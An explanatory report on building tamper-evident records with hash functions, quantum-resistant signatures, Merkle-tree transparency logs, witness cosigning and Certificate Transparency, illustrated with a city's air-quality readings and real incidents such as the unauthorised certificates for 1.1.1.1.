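Shor's algorithm, a method for quantum computers, can recover RSA and elliptic-curve secret keys by exploiting the mathematical structure of these systems. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) cites Google's conclusion that first-generation quantum computers will break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes. Hash functions have no known comparable structure. The best general quantum attack would reduce the work of finding data to match a given SHA-256 hash from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far too many to carry out.

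Rewriting an old record is harder than what most attacks on hash functions achieve. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, but they could choose both files. A forger who wants to alter last March's readings has to match a hash already printed in the newspaper, and nobody has done that even for SHA-1. But an insider who creates the original record can prepare two versions with the same hash, publish the hash and swap the versions later. Archives should therefore retire a hash function once someone can produce such pairs.

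A hash printed in a newspaper needs no signature, so readers could still check records against it if every current signature method failed.

### Moving to quantum-resistant signatures

In 2024, NIST finished its first standards for signatures that should resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which makes it attractive for archives despite its large signatures. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards, and urged organisations to speed up their planned move to them. The NSA's rules for national security systems have a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

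The move to post-quantum cryptography is less advanced for signatures than for encryption. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, software libraries are only beginning to support ML-DSA, although some systems already use it to sign software and certificates. Encryption came first because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer exists. A login signature is needed only for seconds, but somebody may rely on a signed record in 2056, so signed records also need protection against future quantum computers.

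The new methods may have weaknesses too. An AI-assisted attack by Anthropic halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a further NIST standard. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

In November Anthropic also published a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found the attack impractical at the sizes in use, because even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. The group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that let people quickly replace any of them.

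The city cannot quickly replace the chips in 1,000 monitors, but it can switch to a timestamping service that uses SLH-DSA as soon as one is available. Each P-256 signature then has to resist forgery only until the next timestamp covers it. If P-256 is broken while the monitors are still using it, the city will need new chips to protect new readings, but the proof for readings already timestamped will remain valid.

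## Committing records to an append-only log

A newspaper that has only the city's midnight hash to check against must download all 1.44 million of a day's readings to confirm one of them. An append-only log can commit each reading within a second or so of its arrival, and a reader can then check it with less than a kilobyte of extra data.

### Hash chains

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which the operator hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

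- C1 = H(entry 1)
- C2 = H(C1 ‖ entry 2)
- C3 = H(C2 ‖ entry 3)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps work this way. Each hash depends on every entry up to that point, so a change to entry 1 changes every hash from C1 onward. But the operator can recompute the whole chain in minutes, so only someone who kept one of the old hashes would notice the change.

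Checking one old entry is slow because the reader needs every entry (or its hash) between that one and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the average at 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. For a year of the city's readings, the average would be about 263 million hashes, or 8.4 gigabytes.

Short chains are still useful. If monitor 417 chained only its own 1,440 readings each day, checking a reading against the day's last hash would take 720 hashes on average, or 23 kilobytes.

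Some timestamping services use shortcut links, which speed up the search but create several paths through the same history. A dishonest operator could make these paths disagree. Crosby and Wallach point out that someone new to such a log needs every entry to rule this out.

### The tree and its hashing rule

A Merkle tree lets the reader skip nearly all the other entries. The operator hashes each entry to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

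```
                     root
                /            \
           h1-4                h5-8
          /    \              /    \
      h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The rule for computing the hashes has two parts:

- leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The symbols 0x00 and 0x01 stand for single bytes with the values 0 and 1. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *RFC 9162*, a 2021 specification for logs of website certificates, that leaves and nodes need different bytes for second-preimage resistance. This resistance means that nobody can find a second list of entries with the same root.

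Without the extra bytes, a forger could join h1 and h2 into a single 64-byte string and call it an entry, and its hash would be h1-2. Four such strings, one for each pair of readings, would have the same root as the eight real readings, so the operator could claim that the log had only contained four meaningless entries. With the extra bytes, the input to the string's leaf hash starts with a 0 and the input to the node hash starts with a 1, so the two hashes no longer match.

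### Proving that entry 3 is in the log

Suppose entry 3 is "monitor 417, 12:31, 18.4". A newspaper has this entry and a checkpoint, which is the log's signed statement of its current size and root hash. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The newspaper then does four calculations.

1. It hashes the entry to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h3-4.
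3. It combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4.
4. It combines h1-4 with h5-8 to get the root.

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. The match also shows that it is the third entry, because an entry's position determines which hash goes on the left at each step. If somebody has changed 18.4 to 8.4, both h3 and the computed root will be different. To hide the change, the operator would have to find other values for the three hashes that still produce the old root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

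### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to a single checkpoint, so a dishonest operator could rewrite the log, publish a new checkpoint and produce valid inclusion proofs for the rewritten entries. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged.

Say the university saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The proof is again three hashes: h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. With six entries, the tree has four on the left and two on the right, so the two roots are:

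- old root = H(0x01 ‖ h1-4 ‖ h5-6)
- new root = H(0x01 ‖ h1-4 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ h5-6 ‖ h7-8))

The university calculates both roots and compares them with its two checkpoints. If the city has changed entry 2 in the meantime, the new tree has a different h1-4. The old root requires the old value of h1-4 and the new root requires the new one. No single value gives both roots, so the city cannot produce a valid proof.

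The university doesn't need to see any readings to do this, and afterwards it can throw away the older checkpoint. The proof from four entries to eight is even shorter, just h5-8, because the old root is h1-4.

When the number of entries isn't a power of two, Laurie and colleagues give the left side the largest power of two smaller than the total and the right side the rest. They then divide each side by the same rule. For example, seven entries split into four and three. The tree's shape depends only on the number of entries, so the operator cannot rearrange it to suit a false claim.

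### Proof sizes, then and now

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the longest inclusion proof. With 525.6 million entries, an inclusion proof contains at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. A consistency proof contains at most one more hash. If the city kept ten years of readings in one log, the longest inclusion proof would contain 33 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version of the tree in 2009 on four million events from their department's servers, which they replayed 20 times to get 80 million. On one core of an ordinary PC, the prototype added 1,750 events a second and spent 83% of its time signing a new checkpoint for every event. They estimated that it could add 10,500 a second if the signing were moved elsewhere. Proofs for randomly chosen events averaged 3,100 bytes, including some search data as well as the hashes.

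These figures are old, and the prototype's hash function (SHA-1) and 1,024-bit signatures are no longer suitable for a new log. But even that machine could have handled the city's 17 readings a second. It could also have signed less often, because one checkpoint can cover every entry that arrived since the previous one.

### Corrections, searches and absent entries

An inclusion proof for the 18.4 reading does not show that 18.4 is still the city's best figure. Suppose the city discovers in May that monitor 417 was badly calibrated and adds an entry correcting the reading to 16.9. Both entries stay in the log, as they should, so anyone can still quote the old reading with a valid proof.

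A plain log has no short proof that an entry is absent or that no later entry replaces it. Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter (2015), in *Verifiable Data Structures*, call proving either one impractical, since the reader would have to download the whole log. They suggest adding a verifiable map, a Merkle tree with a fixed place for every possible key. Nearly all of its 2^256 places are empty. If the key were "monitor 417, 12:31, 3 March", a short proof would show either the current value or that the place is empty. Somebody still has to replay the whole log occasionally to check that the map was built correctly from it.

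Crosby and Wallach had a different solution for searches, in which each node also stores a summary of the entries below it, such as the highest concentration, and the hashes cover the summaries. Suppose a reporter asks for every reading above 150 micrograms. The operator returns the matches and, for each branch left out, its hash and its maximum. The reporter rebuilds the root and checks that no omitted branch has a maximum above 150.

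This could be very useful to the city, because it lets a reader check that a list of bad days includes every one recorded in the log. But the operator has to choose the summaries when the log starts, and somebody has to check that new entries have correct summaries.

### How Certificate Transparency works

The largest system of this kind records website certificates. A browser trusts a bank's website because a certificate authority has signed a certificate stating that a certain key belongs to the bank's domain. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an intruder controls, can sign the same statement for a criminal's key. McPherrin writes in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that before 2013, somebody could use such a certificate against a few people without attracting wider attention. Certificate Transparency, which a team led by Google introduced that year, puts certificates in public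 logs, where the bank can find a false one.

The authority usually submits a preliminary version of the certificate before issuing it. The log checks that the submission leads back to an authority it accepts, since otherwise anyone could fill the log with junk. It then returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which the authority puts in the finished certificate. Chrome rejects a certificate unless it has receipts from at least two different logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. The logs must have at least two operators between them.

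In the original design, the receipt is only the operator's promise to add the certificate within a maximum merge delay, normally 24 hours, so that websites don't have to wait for the log to update. Once the certificate is added, the next checkpoint covers it. Log monitors (people or companies that check the entries for wrong ones) can then warn the bank about a certificate it never ordered.

If the certificate never appears, the receipt is signed evidence against the operator, but someone has to ask for the inclusion proof. Browsers generally check the receipt but not the proof. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* contrasts this with newer logs such as the one for the Go programming language, where the standard download command checks an inclusion proof for every package. In Valsorda's example, a public directory of encryption keys, the proof is bundled with a checkpoint, so the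 user's computer can check it without contacting the log again.

Valsorda's arrangement suits the city better. The city could publish each reading with its proof and checkpoint in one small file, which a court could check years later even if the city's server no longer existed. Browsers may eventually adopt a similar approach under a proposal called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the certificate itself would contain an inclusion proof.

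Receipts can also be faulty. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes certificates from Cybertrust Japan that contained receipts with invalid signatures. *RFC 9162* advises submitters to check a receipt before relying on it, and an air monitor should do the same before it deletes its own copy of a reading.

### From log servers to tiles

The first generation of logs follows RFC 6962, a specification from 2013. *RFC 9162* was meant to replace it, but Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* does not provide for logs built to the newer specification. An RFC 6962 log keeps its entries in a database, and a server computes each proof on request.

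This design scaled poorly. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues most of the world's public certificates, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that one of Let's Encrypt's test logs failed when its database reached a 16-terabyte limit, and that people trying to read whole logs repeatedly overloaded the servers. Limiting the readers' speed kept the logs running but delayed the discovery of bad certificates. Several important logs also missed their 24-hour deadline, a failure that can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

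In 2023, Valsorda proposed publishing logs in a static or "tiled" form, as ordinary files called tiles that each contain up to 256 entries or hashes. The reader downloads the relevant tiles and assembles the proof, so the server no longer has to calculate anything. Transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* stresses that the hashing and the proofs stay the same.

A tile of 256 hashes covers eight levels of the tree, but its file stores only the lowest level because the reader can calculate the rest. *tiles* (2026), the documentation for a software package that implements the format, adds that stored tiles never change. The city's year of readings needs four layers of tiles, and a reader needs at most seven files of up to 8 kilobytes each to build any inclusion proof. That is far more than 928 bytes, but the files are the same for everyone, so ordinary web caches can serve them.

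The new design also changes the receipt from a promise to add an entry into confirmation that it has been added. Static logs such as Valsorda's Sunlight hold a submission briefly, add a batch to the tree and only then send receipts, each giving the entry's position. Chrome still allows static logs a merge delay of up to one minute, because the specification permits an operator to assign a position first and publish the tile slightly later. Waiting a second or two for a receipt would make no difference to a monitor that takes one reading a minute.

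Merklemap, a company with its own log software, objects in *Static Certificate Transparency* that a reader who has only a certificate's hash can no longer ask the log for a proof. This is a loss for anyone without the receipt, which contains the certificate's position in the log. Merklemap also argues that Chrome's market power, rather than a standards body, is driving the change.

The move to static logs is well advanced but unfinished. Chrome began accepting them in March 2025, provided each certificate also had a receipt from an RFC 6962 log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). By November there were approved static logs from three operators, and DeBlasio's *Discussion* (2025) proposed dropping the condition. Chrome's policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding to its RFC 6962 logs in November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for the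 end of February 2026.

Others are moving more slowly. TrustAsia still ran RFC 6962 logs in May 2026 but had also started to publish their contents as tiles (Yang, 2026, *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency*). Log monitors therefore have to read both kinds of log, and a monitor with outdated software misses whatever appears only in static logs.

A new system has no such history, so the city should start with tiles. It should probably also start a new log each year. Chrome requires something similar of certificate logs. Each one accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, so that no log grows forever. Old logs can then go to an archive. Boneff (2026) reports in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* that Google was switching off its copies of old certificate logs because the Internet Archive now has them.

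### Whole records or only their hashes

The operator also has to decide whether an entry contains the whole reading or only its hash. Log monitors can use whole readings to notice that air monitor 417 reported 15 micrograms while its neighbours reported 60. If entries contain only hashes, they can confirm that an entry exists but not that the reading is plausible.

A serious drawback of logging whole records is that nobody can remove them. This hardly matters for air readings, but it matters a great deal for photographs, which may show a child or a witness in hiding. Valsorda also warns of poisoning, where someone submits offensive or illegal material so that the log has to keep it permanently.

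Hashes avoid most of this, but a plain hash of a short record hides almost nothing. Anyone who knows the monitor and the minute can hash all 10,000 possible concentrations from 0.0 to 999.9 and see which one matches. Valsorda had the same problem with e-mail addresses in the key directory and solved it with a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. For stored records, a simpler method is to add a long random value to each one before hashing and keep that value with the original. If a court later orders the city to delete a photograph, the city destroys the photograph and its random value, and no one can use the hash left in the log to test guesses about what was deleted.

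If the log holds hashes instead of the records themselves, the operator also has to keep the originals. Valsorda points out that an operator who has lost an original looks the same as one who refuses to show it. The operator should therefore store the original safely before adding its hash to the log.

It often works best to record some fields in plain text and hash the rest. If the city also ran street cameras, each entry could give the camera's number and the time in plain text, with a hash of the picture and its random value. Log monitors could then see that camera 12 had no entry for 14:07 without seeing anybody's face.

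### Blockchains and write-once storage

A blockchain mainly adds to a log a procedure by which many computers agree on the next block without trusting any one of them. The city doesn't need that, since it alone decides what goes into its log. Bitcoin handles only about seven transactions a second, so the city could not put 17 readings a second on it individually. The city would still need a Merkle tree to connect each reading to a published root hash. A public blockchain does offer a checkpoint that is very hard to replace later, so it works better as an addition to a log than as a substitute.

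Write-once disks and tapes prevent an intruder who has only a password from overwriting a reading. But a person with access to the building can copy the disk, change one reading on the copy and destroy the original. A reader elsewhere can't detect the swap without a saved checkpoint, whose root would differ from that of the altered copy.

Hash trees work well with write-once storage. Crosby and Wallach noticed that once a branch of the tree is full, its hash never changes, so an operator can write each entry and each finished hash to write-once storage in a fixed order. They also considered relying on tamper-resistant hardware instead of outside checks, but objected that such hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, whereas a log needs only sound cryptography and somebody to check it.

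### Where the checkpoint comes from

Every proof in this section ends with a comparison against a root hash, so the reader needs a trustworthy copy of that hash. A forger could build a tree of invented readings and send the newspaper an entry, a proof and a root that are consistent with one another. The newspaper can detect this forgery by checking the signature on the checkpoint, provided it already has the log's public key from a reliable source.

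Many programs that read logs don't verify them. *The names tiles Static CT API extension*, a mailing-list post, describes a review of two new programs for reading certificate logs. Neither checked the checkpoint's signature or whether the entries belonged under its root. Those programs probably only collected domain names, so little harm followed, but the log would be pointless if a court's software skipped the same checks.

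A genuine checkpoint can also be out of date. If the city gives a log monitor last Tuesday's checkpoint, every proof succeeds, but the monitor can't see any records added since then. Valsorda's first version of the key directory had this flaw, and the corrected version checks the time on the checkpoint's outside countersignatures.

A signature doesn't protect readers against the holder of the signing key. The city could sign one checkpoint for the newspaper, with 18.4 in the tree, and another for a court, with 8.4, and each reader's proofs would be valid against the checkpoint they had. This problem is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues leave it outside their specification and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until somebody solves it.

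## Having outsiders check the log

The city needs two trees of readings that differ only in one entry to show a newspaper 18.4 and a court 8.4. It signs both roots, then gives the newspaper the checkpoint for one tree and the court the checkpoint for the other, so each reader's checks succeed.

The city can continue this split view for years by adding every new reading to both trees and sending each reader consistency proofs from that reader's own tree. At 17 readings per second, maintaining another tree takes almost no extra resources. But the city can never move a reader from one tree to the other, because no consistency proof connects them. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for the format of checkpoints, forbids an operator to sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Two signed checkpoints with the same size and different roots are therefore strong evidence against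 the city, whose best defense would be that somebody stole its key. The newspaper and the court could obtain this evidence by comparing their 32-byte roots, but they have no particular reason to contact each other.

### Readers comparing notes

Designers of early logs expected readers to exchange checkpoints, which they called gossip. A design document from Sigsum, a free-software project that logs signatures, describes gossip as the way transparency logs detect split views. Gossip requires no new authority and very little data. If the newspaper and the court have checkpoints of different sizes, they can ask the city for a consistency proof between them, which the city can't supply if it has two trees.

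Readers have not used gossip much. A draft internet standard for gossip about website certificates expired unfinished in 2018. But Andrew Ayer, who runs the log monitor Cert Spotter, explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that log monitors in Certificate Transparency collect checkpoints and look for two with the same size but different roots. This catches an operator who shows different versions to different monitors, but not one who shows every monitor the same version and shows the other only to a single victim's browser.

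Browsers could also check the log, but querying it about a certificate reveals which website the user is visiting. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes Certificate Transparency as still vulnerable to split views and proposes that log monitors gossip with one another and jointly sign what they agree on, so that browsers don't have to query the log.

Users of the Go programming language, for example, can already check the public log of Go packages. They upload the latest checkpoint saved on their computer to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, which compares it with its own copy of the log, which had 50,138,204 entries in February 2026. Probably few users do this, because they have to run a command.

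Gossip can also come too late to help some victims. Valsorda argued in a 2024 talk, *Modern Transparency Logs*, that it doesn't protect against the compromise of a whole system. If a false log entry persuades a computer to install malicious software, the intruder can delete the incriminating checkpoint before the computer sends it to anyone. The court would be better off because its checkpoint would survive, but the judge might rule before anyone compared that checkpoint with others.

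### What a witness stores, checks and signs

Before readers rely on a checkpoint, an outside party called a witness checks that the log has only grown, then countersigns the checkpoint. Readers reject checkpoints without enough of these cosignatures. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a public specification, defines the exchange between logs and witnesses.

For each log, the witness stores the log's public key and the latest checkpoint it has cosigned. Suppose that checkpoint covers 1,000,000 readings and a minute later the log has 1,001,000. The city sends the old size, a consistency proof and the new signed checkpoint. The witness then takes these steps:

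1. It checks the signature on the new checkpoint against the log's public key.
2. It checks that the old size matches the size it last cosigned. If it doesn't, the witness replies with the correct size so that the city can send the right proof.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots have to be identical.
4. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature with the current time.

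The witness has to compare the old size and save the new checkpoint as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests could arrive together, for 1,001,000 and 1,002,000 readings, and the witness could check both against 1,000,000. If it saved the larger checkpoint first and then overwrote it with the smaller one, its saved checkpoint would no longer cover the last 1,000 readings it had approved. The city could then get the witness to approve a different version of those readings.

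According to *tlog cosignature*, a cosignature means only that, at the given time, the largest consistent checkpoint the witness had seen for this log had this root. The first cosignature means even less, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. A witness never sees the readings, so it would cosign a log full of invented numbers as long as nobody changed them later.

When a consistency proof fails, the witness refuses to sign but may keep the request as possible evidence of cheating. The failure could also come from a software error. Two valid signatures on different roots for the same size are much harder to explain as an error.

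Because a witness stores so little, one small server can handle thousands of logs. Waiting for the witnesses added less than a second to each update of the public key directory that Valsorda built. The city can add the cosignatures to the small file that already contains each reading's proof and checkpoint, so readers don't have to contact the witnesses.

### How many witnesses have to sign

Suppose there are n witnesses, of whom f may cheat by signing anything, and readers require cosignatures from k of them. The city prepares two conflicting checkpoints. An honest witness signs at most one, since no consistency proof leads from it to the other, but a cheat can sign both. Together, the two checkpoints can therefore collect at most

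(n − f) + 2f = n + f

cosignatures. The city needs 2k to get both approved, so a split view is impossible if 2k is greater than n + f:

k > (n + f) / 2

With seven witnesses and two cheats, k has to exceed 4.5, so readers should require five cosignatures. Four would be too few, because the two cheats could sign both checkpoints while two honest witnesses signed the first and another two signed the second, giving each checkpoint four.

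Requiring more cosignatures makes it easier for absent witnesses to stop the log. If the f dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the n − f honest ones must supply enough cosignatures by themselves, which is possible only if n is greater than 3f.

| Witnesses (n) | Cheats tolerated (f) | Cosignatures required (k) | Witnesses that can be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
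| 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

A rule requiring cosignatures from two of three witnesses fails if even one witness cheats. Valsorda's directory uses this rule with witnesses run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's own organisation, Geomys, which also runs the directory. To show a split view, Geomys could have its witness sign both versions, and would then need only Google's cosignature on one and Mullvad's on the other. This is tolerable in a demonstration, but the city shouldn't count its own witness towards the two.

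Some systems let ordinary readers rely on fewer cosignatures than log monitors do, so that a few absent witnesses don't stop the service. In Valsorda's example, readers need three out of ten and monitors need at least eight, so the two groups of witnesses always have at least one member in common. Eight is enough only if no witness cheats, because the two numbers must add up to more than the number of witnesses plus the number of cheats. With two cheats among the ten, monitors would need all ten cosignatures, and a cheat could block them by refusing to sign.

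### Log monitors that see only old checkpoints

Even with a sound quorum, the city can hide an entry from a log monitor by giving it only last Tuesday's checkpoint. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a page of design notes, describes the attack. On Thursday the city adds a false reading, gets honest cosignatures on the new checkpoint and gives that checkpoint to the court. The city has only added to the log, so nobody can prove afterwards that it or any witness broke a rule.

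Log monitors can catch this by checking the age of the cosignatures. An honest witness won't cosign a checkpoint smaller than the last one it approved, so the city can't get a fresh cosignature on Tuesday's checkpoint from any honest witness that signed Thursday's. If the city publishes a checkpoint every minute, a log monitor could raise an alarm after ten minutes without a freshly cosigned one. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists as an open question how log monitors should get enough cosignatures when readers need fewer than monitors do.

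### The public witness network in 2026

The specifications and software exist, but few independent organisations offer witnesses that the city could rely on. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built computers that trusted custodians keep in various places. This arrangement makes it harder for someone to seize all the devices or coerce all the custodians. But one team at Google operates the network, and according to the post, that team is the only organisation whose reputation backs it. The 15 devices are therefore closer to one witness than to 15 in the formula.

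A newer effort, the Witness Network, maintains shared lists of logs that witnesses load automatically, so a log operator can apply once and get cosignatures from several organisations. Most of these witnesses are still for testing. Google offers a development witness and a more stable staging witness, staging being the last stage before full service, and is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a staging witness that the company has tested with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. The company's production witness is still being built and has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users have "decent odds of encountering bugs".

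Sigsum has a policy for production use, which lists logs and witnesses and sets how many witnesses must sign. Its three witnesses are run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent company and calls this a weakness. Someone with power over the parent might be able to influence all three.

The city would do better to recruit its own seven witnesses. The newspaper, the university and the rival city are already candidates, and a court, a hospital, a second university and one public witness operator would complete the list. The witnesses should have different owners, and preferably different hosting companies, because an intruder who controls a shared host could control every witness on it.

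### When one log counts as several

A quorum also depends on the reader's software counting logs correctly. In July 2026 the maintainers of sigstore-go, a library for checking software signatures, disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-49834. Users could set the library to accept a signature only if at least two logs had recorded it, so that an intruder in one log couldn't forge the evidence alone. But as OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) explains, the library counted verified entries even when they came from the same log.

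An intruder who controlled one log could therefore forge two entries at different positions and meet the two-log requirement. The library could also count one certificate log's receipts several times. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* reproduces an advisory whose only workaround is to rely on trusted logs, which defeats the purpose of requiring two. The advisory lists version 1.1.5 as the fix, but OSV's record lists 1.2.0, so 1.2.0 or later is the safer choice. Cosign, a widely used Sigstore tool, was unaffected only because it requires a single log and so never had this protection.

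The city's readers could easily make the same mistake with witnesses by counting one witness as two. The witness protocol lets one witness return several cosignatures made with different keys, and IPng Networks publishes two public keys for each of its witnesses, one of them quantum-resistant. The readers' software should group keys by organisation before counting.

Another flaw, disclosed in August, allowed a false package to bypass Go's log. Go's download command checked the inclusion proof but also accepted unrelated, unauthenticated hashes in the same reply. According to OSV's *GO-2026-6180* (2026), a dishonest log operator working with a dishonest download server could use this to deliver a package that wasn't in the log. Witnesses and log monitors could have checked every entry without finding anything wrong.

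### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even if a log is run honestly and is well witnessed, it can contain false entries, and somebody has to read it to find them. transparency.dev compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, which help to reconstruct a theft but don't stop the thief from leaving. Anyone can check some logs for errors, for example by checking that no version of a Go package has two different hashes. But when a log records website certificates, usually only the owner of an address knows whether they ordered the certificate.

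The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who had the matching secret keys and could intercept the traffic could have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina.

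All twelve were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them for more than 18 months, even though it runs certificate logs itself and offers its customers alerts about certificates they didn't order. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons. Its alert system didn't cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for a company with so many names and certificates, so staff couldn't keep up with manual review. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains.

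Outsiders found the certificates. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the question on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, but misjudged the importance of both. It reacted only on 3 September, to a message on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), as the message was titled, identified three certificates that were still valid.

After that, the logs helped Cloudflare work quickly. It declared an incident at 12:08 and had a list of nine unauthorised certificates by 12:23. Fina revoked the last three valid certificates the next morning, including one that had been valid for more than 100 days. It had revoked the other nine of the twelve earlier, four of them within five minutes of issuing them.

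Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing, that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly, and that it had destroyed the secret keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify the last claim, but it found no evidence of misuse. Historical routing records showed no sign that anyone had diverted the service's traffic, though Cloudflare can't detect interception closer to the user. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, unlike Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla, and moved to block the certificates within hours of hearing from Cloudflare.

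Cloudflare was also lucky, because it would have found nothing in the logs if Fina had not logged its test certificates. Laurie and colleagues hoped that programs would eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force authorities to record them all. Browsers refuse such certificates, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't.

Cloudflare promised to extend its alerts to 1.1.1.1 and the other addresses they had missed, and to change how it sorts reports from outsiders. It also began building a tool for searching its certificate data and working to get programs other than browsers to require logging. Meanwhile, readers of the mailing list found more suspicious certificates from Fina, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several for private network addresses, which no public certificate should contain.

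The city's log monitor could fail in the same ways. It might check new readings carefully but ignore corrections, or flag so many ordinary differences between neighbouring monitors that someone turns the alerts off. The university could test for this by occasionally submitting an entry for monitor 1,001, which doesn't exist, and timing how long a person takes to respond. Some entries also need to be checked by a particular person. The university can judge whether 18.4 is plausible, but only the technician who visited monitor 417 can confirm that the correction to 16.9 followed a real calibration.

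### Logs that broke by accident

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert, and calculated their root. It didn't match the root in DigiCert's signed checkpoint. Ayer reported this the next morning, and Chrome's team had noticed problems too.

Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that a bit had changed before the checkpoint was signed, so Ayer calculated the entry's correct hash and tried flipping each bit in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte produced a hash that was in the tree. In a message to the mailing list, Ayer suggested a cosmic ray or a similar hardware error as the likely cause.

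DigiCert couldn't repair the Yeti 2022 log, so the log had to become read-only. DigiCert would have had to find a certificate whose hash was the damaged value, which is infeasible, or change the tree to fit the entry. Changing the tree would have meant signing a second root for a size it had already signed, as a dishonest operator would. When an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, returned wrong entries, its operator could correct them because the tree itself was sound.

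Witnesses would not have caught the error. The tree grew consistently on top of the damaged hash, so every consistency proof that spanned it would have been valid. Only someone who downloaded the entries and rebuilt the tree could have found it.

Similar failures have continued. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the end of another DigiCert log after unrecoverable errors in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*. In September 2025, IPng Networks retired a log in which a software bug had put wrong data at two positions. According to Ayer, none of the seven failures before Yeti 2022 affected web users. Browsers require receipts from several logs, and they still give some credit to receipts that a log issued while it was in good standing.

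The city can similarly limit the damage by sending each reading to two logs on separate machines. It should also rebuild each new part of the tree from the stored readings before signing a checkpoint, while it can still correct a flipped bit. If a log breaks anyway, the city should freeze it, explain what happened and start another. The frozen log would remain useful because every reading except the damaged one would still have a valid inclusion proof.

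### Who checks what in the city

| Who | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Air monitor 417 | That its reading has a valid inclusion proof under a cosigned checkpoint | Before it deletes its own copy |
| The city | That the tree matches the stored readings | Before it signs each checkpoint |
| Seven witnesses with different owners | That the log has only grown since the last checkpoint they cosigned | Every minute |
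| The newspaper, a court or any other reader | The monitor's signature, the inclusion proof and cosignatures from at least five of the seven organisations | Whenever they rely on a reading |
| The university, as log monitor | That the cosignatures are recent, that all the entries together produce the signed root, and that the readings and corrections are plausible | Continuously |
| The maintenance contractor | That every calibration logged in its name took place | Weekly |
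| The university and the newspaper together | That a person responds to a planted entry for monitor 1,001 | Every few months, unannounced |

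## Making sure that every event reaches the record

Proofs from a log can show that its entries have not changed, but the log contains no trace of a reading that was never added. Suppose monitor 417 measures 18.4 at 12:31 and the reading never leaves the device. The city builds its tree without the reading, the witnesses cosign the checkpoint, and every proof the newspaper requests is valid.

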